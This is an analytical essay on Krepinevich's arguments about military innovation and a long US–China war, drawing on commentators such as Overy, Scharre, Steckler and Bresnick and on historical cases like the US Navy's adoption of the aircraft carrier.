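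In *The Big One*, the two homelands are partly off limits, so the fighting spreads to the open sea, the seabed, space, computer networks and the territory of smaller allies, and perhaps as far as the Horn of Africa. Both sides attack military targets first, then turn to ports, cargo ships and undersea cables. Krepinevich suggests that they may prefer damage they can reverse, such as jamming a satellite instead of destroying its ground station, or seizing a ship instead of sinking it. That would be less provocative and would leave each side with something to trade in peace talks.

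A war like this would use up weapons very quickly. Krepinevich warned in 2023 that the United States and its allies could not rapidly increase munitions production, and the 2026 war with Iran confirmed his warning. Scharre estimates in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that in 39 days of fighting the United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. A nine-month war with China would last seven times as long, against a much stronger opponent.

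Krepinevich also worries about America's Asian allies, which each have their own arrangement with Washington but no NATO-style promise to defend one another. He expects Japan and Australia to join the war, but Japan might escalate on its own or make a separate peace if Chinese attacks on its ports cut off its food. He therefore wants Japan to stockpile food and fuel, and wants missile defences and mine-clearing forces at its ports before a war. India could strengthen the American side, and Russia the Chinese side.

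He thinks China's people might endure a long war better, citing their supposed capacity to "eat bitterness". This is the least supported claim in the essay. If the party fears the public's reaction to defeat, as Henley argues, it may also fear their reaction to years of shortages and unemployment.

### Does a long war still reward the first to innovate?

Mastering new methods first helps less in a long war than in a short one. Germany's new methods defeated France before the French could adapt, but they couldn't defeat Britain, which was an island, or the Soviet Union, which was too big. By 1945 the Allies were fighting in much the same way as Germany, with many more tanks and aircraft. Nuclear weapons make a quick, decisive victory even less likely, so the slower side in a US–China war would probably have time to learn.

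Krepinevich partly concedes this in the 2023 report. He thinks no operational concept will be exactly right, so the opening will favour the side whose concept is "less wrong". After that, the advantage may go to the side that corrects its mistakes faster and on a large enough scale, which a good second mover does well.

Being first would still matter in the opening weeks. If China took islands in the First Island Chain, the coalition would have to cross the no man's land to retake them, with losses Krepinevich thinks it could hardly accept. Innovation could therefore determine where the front line settles, after which the course of the war would depend on industry and adaptation. His warning about silver medals applies much better to France in 1940 than to two continent-sized nuclear powers.

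### Catching up and spreading out

In Overy's history of military innovation, rivals catch up and every lead soon disappears. Krepinevich agrees that leads are temporary, so the two disagree about how much a temporary lead is worth. Overy notes that American superiority in precision warfare did not stop China and Russia from challenging it. But a temporary lead can still decide a war, and this one lasted long enough for the United States to defeat Iraq's army twice.

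Overy also complains that Krepinevich never really asks why states keep racing. Overy's own explanation is that no state feels safe enough to fall behind, though he thinks slowing down and cooperating would make more sense. This gap affects Krepinevich's policy advice. He quotes Chinese military writers who fear American strikes on their coastal cities, yet he treats China's build-up mainly as a bid for dominance. If fear also drives the build-up, putting more American missiles on nearby islands could both deter an attack and speed up the race.

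The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country gains more from spreading an important technology widely than from inventing it. Overy applies the point to weapons, which a military must have in large numbers. Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution already requires the new technology to reach a significant number of systems, but he also observes that a small part of a force can have an outsized effect, as Germany's armoured divisions did in 1940 and American stealth aircraft did in 1991. Those campaigns were short, and Ding's argument would matter much more in the long war Krepinevich describes in *The Big One*.

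Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, questions whether AI will give anyone much of a lead. He compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, a general technology with many uses. If the AI that armies need is close to what companies sell, it will spread quickly and the first mover will gain little. But if the most useful military AI comes from defence laboratories, or needs more computing power than most countries can afford, early adopters could gain a lot.

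### The balance in 2026

Both of Horowitz's possibilities are now partly true. Scharre finds that Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months, in part because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. He calls this "essentially technological parity". Computing power spreads much less easily, because American, Japanese and Dutch companies control important steps in making advanced chips. Two militaries with equally good models could still differ greatly in how many copies they can run at once. Scharre therefore wants tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Those controls would do little to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so he also wants a crackdown on the copying. He notes that AI companies can slow the spread by holding back their most advanced systems. The aim is to give the American military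 more time to adopt the technology, for example by stretching a three-month lead to eighteen months.

That is a short lead by the standards of military history, and Scharre does not expect it to win a war by itself. He cites a study by Stephen Biddle of land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that opponents' technology differed in age by less than three years on average. Scharre thinks being first to adopt a new tool matters more than being first to develop it. This supports Krepinevich's emphasis on mastering a technology over inventing it. It also means that America's leading AI companies don't guarantee it a military advantage. The US Army is buying about 50,000 drones, a tiny fraction of what Ukraine makes in a year, and a Chinese company, DJI, dominates the commercial market that small military drones grew out of.

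The best evidence on Chinese adoption comes from *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), also in Foreign Affairs, for which Sam Bresnick and colleagues at Georgetown University examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. The requests include drone swarms, software that tracks ships, tools that help commanders make decisions, and deepfakes for deceiving an enemy. Many of the projects have short deadlines, which lets the PLA try ideas cheaply and drop the failures. Chinese strategists expect AI to bring a new revolution in military affairs, much as Krepinevich said they did. But a procurement request shows what the PLA wants, and is weak evidence of how much of it units in the field can use.

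Bresnick and colleagues are more positive than Scharre about the American position. They think the United States still leads in computing power, skilled people and operational experience, though any technological lead may be "short-lived". Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, goes further in *The Mirage of China's Military Edge*. His essay appeared alongside Scharre's in the Foreign Affairs issue *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026).

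China's biggest difficulty may be its officers. According to Bresnick and colleagues, China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command to keep up in a fast-moving war, and they hope AI can make up for officers' limited combat experience. The PLA also lacks much of the battlefield data needed to train such systems. Officers with so little experience would then have to judge advice from software trained on little data from real war, and they could easily misread a warning or a diplomatic signal.

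## What does he say defence institutions must change?

Krepinevich wants the American military to decide which war it is preparing for, test its plans against a realistic enemy, and keep the officers behind new ideas in their jobs for about ten years. He bases this advice on four militaries that, in his account, mastered a new way of fighting before their rivals.

### Four innovators and what they shared

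Before 1914, torpedoes and submarines threatened the Royal Navy, so under Admiral Fisher it gave up blockading enemy ports at close range and built battle cruisers for distant seas and flotillas of small torpedo craft for home waters. Between the wars, the German army combined tanks, aircraft and radio to break through a trench line and advance before the defenders could form another. The US Navy replaced the battleship with the aircraft carrier as its main striking force. After disappointing results over Vietnam, the US Air Force rebuilt its training and used stealth aircraft and guided bombs to disable Iraq's air defences in 1991.

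The course notes list eight features that all four shared. Six have already been mentioned: a clear vision, long-serving leaders, hard exercises, new measures of effectiveness, hedging and speed. The other two are technology that made the change possible and a new operational concept.

He took most of these to Congress in December 2023, in a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *Back to the Future* (2024). He said that General Wilbur Creech ran the Air Force's Tactical Air Command for six years, and that the general before him had similar ideas. Fisher promoted a circle of followers, nicknamed the Fish Pond, who could carry on after he left. He also had to defend his reforms before a committee chaired by the prime minister, because admirals and politicians had organised against him. Krepinevich told the subcommittee that there will be "blood on the streets" if a military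 is really changing how it fights, and he regards such opposition as a good sign.

### How the carrier overtook the battleship

Naval officers of the 1920s judged a warship largely by its armour and the weight of shell it could fire, so carriers looked weak to them. A battleship with eight 16-inch guns fired more than seven tons of shell in a single broadside. In a few minutes it could fire three broadsides, which outweighed the bombs of forty aircraft carrying 1,000 pounds each. But its guns reached only about 20 miles, while by 1942 carrier aircraft could strike at about 200. A carrier could therefore attack across a hundred times the area of sea, an advantage officers would miss if they compared only broadsides.

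The old measure also determined what the navy first wanted from aircraft. In 1919 the battleship Texas used an aircraft to spot where its shells fell, and its shooting improved. Aircraft had proved useful by making battleships more effective, so it was natural to treat them as support for battleships.

Officers formed a different idea through war games at the Naval War College under Admiral William Sims, where players commanded carriers that the navy did not yet own. They learned that guns fire in a steady stream whereas aircraft deliver their bombs in one large pulse, so the number of aircraft a carrier could launch together mattered a great deal. The side that struck first might wreck the enemy's flight decks and face no counterattack. Hughes set out the same logic decades later in his salvo model.

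Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925 and tested the idea at sea. His only carrier was Langley, a converted coal ship that operated about 14 aircraft. Reeves drilled the deck crews to launch and recover aircraft faster. They also began to park aircraft at the front of the deck behind a safety barrier, so they no longer had to lower each one into the hold before the next could land. Within a few years Langley was operating 42 aircraft, which tripled its striking power without altering its size. Reeves had also given the navy a new measure of effectiveness, the number of aircraft a carrier could launch at once.

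The fleet then tested carriers against a thinking opponent in annual exercises called fleet problems. In 1929 the new carrier Saratoga left the main force, approached the Panama Canal from an unexpected direction and launched about 70 aircraft before dawn. The umpires ruled that the raid had destroyed the canal's locks, but also that the defenders had sunk Saratoga. The exercise therefore showed that carriers were vulnerable as well as able to strike from a distance.

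Rear Admiral William Moffett protected this work in Washington. He ran the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to build a career path for aviators. From 1926 the law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so an ambitious young officer could choose flying and still hope to command a ship.

Some of the hedging was accidental. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but allowed the navy to finish two battle-cruiser hulls as the carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The navy then deliberately tried several sizes, which Krepinevich described to the subcommittee as "small carriers, big carriers, Goldilocks carriers". It also bought level bombers, dive bombers and torpedo bombers because nobody knew which would work best against ships. Once the war had shown which types worked best, American industry could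 build them faster than Japan could.

The answers came in 1942, when two fleets fought the Battle of the Coral Sea in May without their ships sighting each other. At Midway in June, American dive bombers sank four Japanese carriers, while the United States lost one. Level bombers hit nothing there and the torpedo squadrons lost most of their aircraft, which shows the value of having hedged by developing several kinds of air attack. Some battleship officers had remained unconvinced even after Pearl Harbor, but after Midway few could argue that battleship guns would decide the war in the Pacific.

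### Why he marks the American military down

Krepinevich concludes in the book that today's American forces show "few, if any" of the traits of successful innovators, as quoted by Rocky Mountain Navy. His main complaint is that they have not defined the problem they are trying to solve. During the Cold War, each service could explain its part in defending NATO. The Army and Air Force planned to stop the first Soviet attack and strike the waves behind it. The Navy planned to hold Soviet submarines north of the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the Marines stored equipment in Norway so they could reach its airfields first. He told the subcommittee that nothing comparable existed for the First Island Chain.

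Krepinevich uses AirSea Battle as his example of how a concept gets weakened. The Air Force and Navy began work on it in 2009 to counter anti-access/area denial, and his think tank, CSBA, published a detailed version aimed at China the next year. The Pentagon publicly insisted that the concept was not directed at any particular country. The Army and Marines complained that it neglected land forces, while outside critics warned that attacks on the Chinese mainland could lead to nuclear war. In 2015 the Pentagon brought in the other services and renamed it the Joint Concept for Access and Maneuver in the Global Commons. Later joint concepts have replaced it.

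AirSea Battle, a plan for a specific fight, had become a general statement that every service could sign. Krepinevich is not neutral on this, since his colleagues helped develop the original plan. Critics also had a serious objection about escalation, which his later concept of Archipelagic Defense doesn't fully answer. But his complaint holds even if AirSea Battle was a bad plan, because the Pentagon could have replaced it with a better answer to the same problem.

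Without such an answer, a military has no standard for deciding what to buy. In a passage that Joshua Huminski quotes in Diplomatic Courier, Krepinevich warns of "program momentum", in which the Pentagon keeps fielding whatever is already in production. Individual services also have their own preferences. Krepinevich told the subcommittee that in the 1930s the US Army's cavalry defended the horse against the tank by carrying horses to field exercises on trucks.

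His other reasons are the turnover of commanders and the pace of procurement. Joint Forces Command was meant to develop and test ways for the services to fight together, and Krepinevich sat on its advisory board. He recalled that its commanders typically stayed for a year or two, although General James Mattis served for almost three. The Pentagon closed it in 2011, and Krepinevich thinks joint experiments have been weak since. On procurement, he cites General John Hyten, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who complained that "the entire process is broken".

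### The remedies

Krepinevich said at the hearing that if he were defence secretary, one of his first requests would be "tell me how you're going to defend the first island chain". Planners would know from the answer which weapons to buy and which to retire. They would also have a reason to change what they measure, for instance from the number of ships to their range, or to the number of missiles available for a long fight.

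He would test the answer at a new training centre, perhaps in Australia, where instruments record every move and a permanent opposing force fights as the Chinese military would. The United States did this in the Cold War with units that imitated Soviet tactics. He wants to try "turtle defenses" there, in which troops on the islands dig in underground, as the Japanese did on Iwo Jima. He also values exercises because they change minds. In 1937 German officers watched a whole panzer division manoeuvre for the first time, and he doubts any written study could have impressed them as much.

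Krepinevich complained that officers get two years "to do a 10-year job", according to *Experts*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine report on the same hearing. In about 2008, he had proposed a plan to Mattis under which a promising officer would get three years at Joint Forces Command, another three if the work was going well, and then four as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The review after three years matters because it lets the Pentagon remove someone who is pursuing a bad idea.

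### Can four successes show what causes success?

One objection in the course notes is that Krepinevich mostly studies winners. All four of his militaries had all eight features, so comparing them can't show which features were essential. Hindsight is also a problem, because people may judge an admiral to be visionary rather than stubborn only because his side won. A proper test would also need militaries that had the features and failed, and others that succeeded without them.

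France in 1940 comes close to the first kind. General Maurice Gamelin became chief of the army's general staff in 1931 and was still in command when Germany attacked about nine years later, close to the ten years Krepinevich asks for. The French had a clearly defined opponent and a worked-out concept for a slow, carefully controlled battle. Krepinevich would answer that they were only improving the methods of the last war, which is fair. But then long tenure and a clear challenge can entrench a mistake, and much depends on exercises harsh enough to expose it.

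Japan complicates the carrier case. Overy argues that the Americans imitated the Japanese, who took a carrier fleet to Midway and lost it. Japan had grouped six carriers into a single striking force in 1941, before the US Navy did anything similar. The efforts of Reeves and Moffett explain why the US Navy was able to fight a carrier battle, but not why it won at Midway. American codebreakers had learned of the Japanese operation in advance, and luck played a large part in the timing of the decisive attack.

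Overy finds the other cases mixed too. The new British battleships fought only one major fleet action, at Jutland in 1916, and it was indecisive. Three of the battle cruisers Fisher had championed blew up. Germany's lead in armoured warfare was brief, and its wartime work on rockets and guided weapons did not help it. Krepinevich could reply that after Jutland the German fleet went home and the British blockade continued, which was what Fisher's strategy required. He also admits that the battle exposed faults in British range-finding and command. But keeping an existing superiority is a smaller gain than the decisive advantage he associates with being first.

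The argument for running demanding exercises withstands these objections best, because the steps from cause to effect can be traced. War games suggested that large strikes mattered, Reeves worked out how to launch them, and the fleet problems showed what they could do and how easily a carrier might be lost. The evidence for the other features depends much more on their having been present in successful cases.

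### What the Pentagon has tried

The Marine Corps came closest to following his advice, and started before the book appeared. General David Berger's plan, Force Design 2030, gave up the Corps's tanks and much of its artillery to create small units that could fire anti-ship missiles from islands. The plan addressed a specific problem, and retired Marines attacked it fiercely. Krepinevich told the subcommittee that whether or not Berger had the right idea, "you knew he was trying to do something". Huminski thinks the backlash is a bad sign for reform in the larger services.

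The Pentagon has put more effort into speed. In 2023 it launched Replicator, which was supposed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Steckler reports in a 2026 Carnegie study that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. Replicator also came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them. It supplied technology but not the operational concept that Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution also requires.

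LUCAS, an attack drone that SpektreWorks copied from Iran's Shahed, went much better. The company, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. This is a small example of the second-mover advantage that Krepinevich admires in Fisher's navy. Steckler cautions, however, that nobody yet knows how many of the drones the company can build.

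Steckler's eight bottlenecks are technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. Krepinevich's diagnosis covers culture, bureaucracy and integration well. It covers politics and technology less well, because better concepts won't stop Congress from protecting an old aircraft or give a small drone enough computing power to navigate by itself. It partly covers industry, since he wants factories that can outpace a rival's, but American drone makers still depend on China for batteries and rare earths.

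Steckler's most telling case complicates Krepinevich's call for persistence. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the scheme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for sticking with it. The programme had the decade that Krepinevich says innovation needs, but junior officers had no way to report that the idea wasn't working, so Steckler wants anonymous channels for reporting failures. These would be a useful addition to Krepinevich's proposals, which rely heavily on senior leaders.

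Recent reforms have removed some of the obstacles to speed. The Pentagon has abolished its slow process for approving joint requirements and put a single executive in charge of each family of weapons. Steckler warns that the old process helped to define what the military needed. Removing it without a clear operational concept could let the Pentagon buy the wrong things faster. In May 2025 the Pentagon also cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. This goes against the spirit of Krepinevich's advice on field exercises, because weapons tests also find faults before an enemy does. Steckler mentions a warship captain who delayed installing an AI update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis because he was unsure about using it in combat.

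Defence institutions also still use old measures of performance. Steckler cites an official who said AI raised the number of targets American staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, but Steckler finds that this brought no strategic success, and compares counting targets to counting sorties in Vietnam. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) agrees with Krepinevich that the American problem is institutional, and blames the choice of metrics in particular. He argues that procurement officials reward accuracy and reliability when they should look at the cost of each effect, the rate of production and the time needed to field an improvement.

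Krepinevich's model for cost per effect is Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000 and has destroyed equipment worth millions. He cites a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, which is a Russian claim. Cost per effect could also mislead American planners if they applied it from Ukraine without adjustment. An export version of the Lancet flies 45 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A drone with that range could not cross the strait, however little it cost, which supports Krepinevich's view that the choice of measure depends on the operational challenge.

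The Pentagon has acted on that first remedy, but not in the way he recommended. Ruzic notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy puts the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second. The ranking is clear, but it doesn't set out how to defend an island. Steckler's survey of reforms includes neither the kind of training centre Krepinevich wants nor longer tours for senior commanders.

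The Pentagon has at least created a new institution, the Autonomous Warfare Command. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, praised it in October 2026 but still called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change" (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*, Defense News). The closest precedent for the command in Krepinevich's cases is the Bureau of Aeronautics, which had the same chief for twelve years and had influence over its officers' careers.
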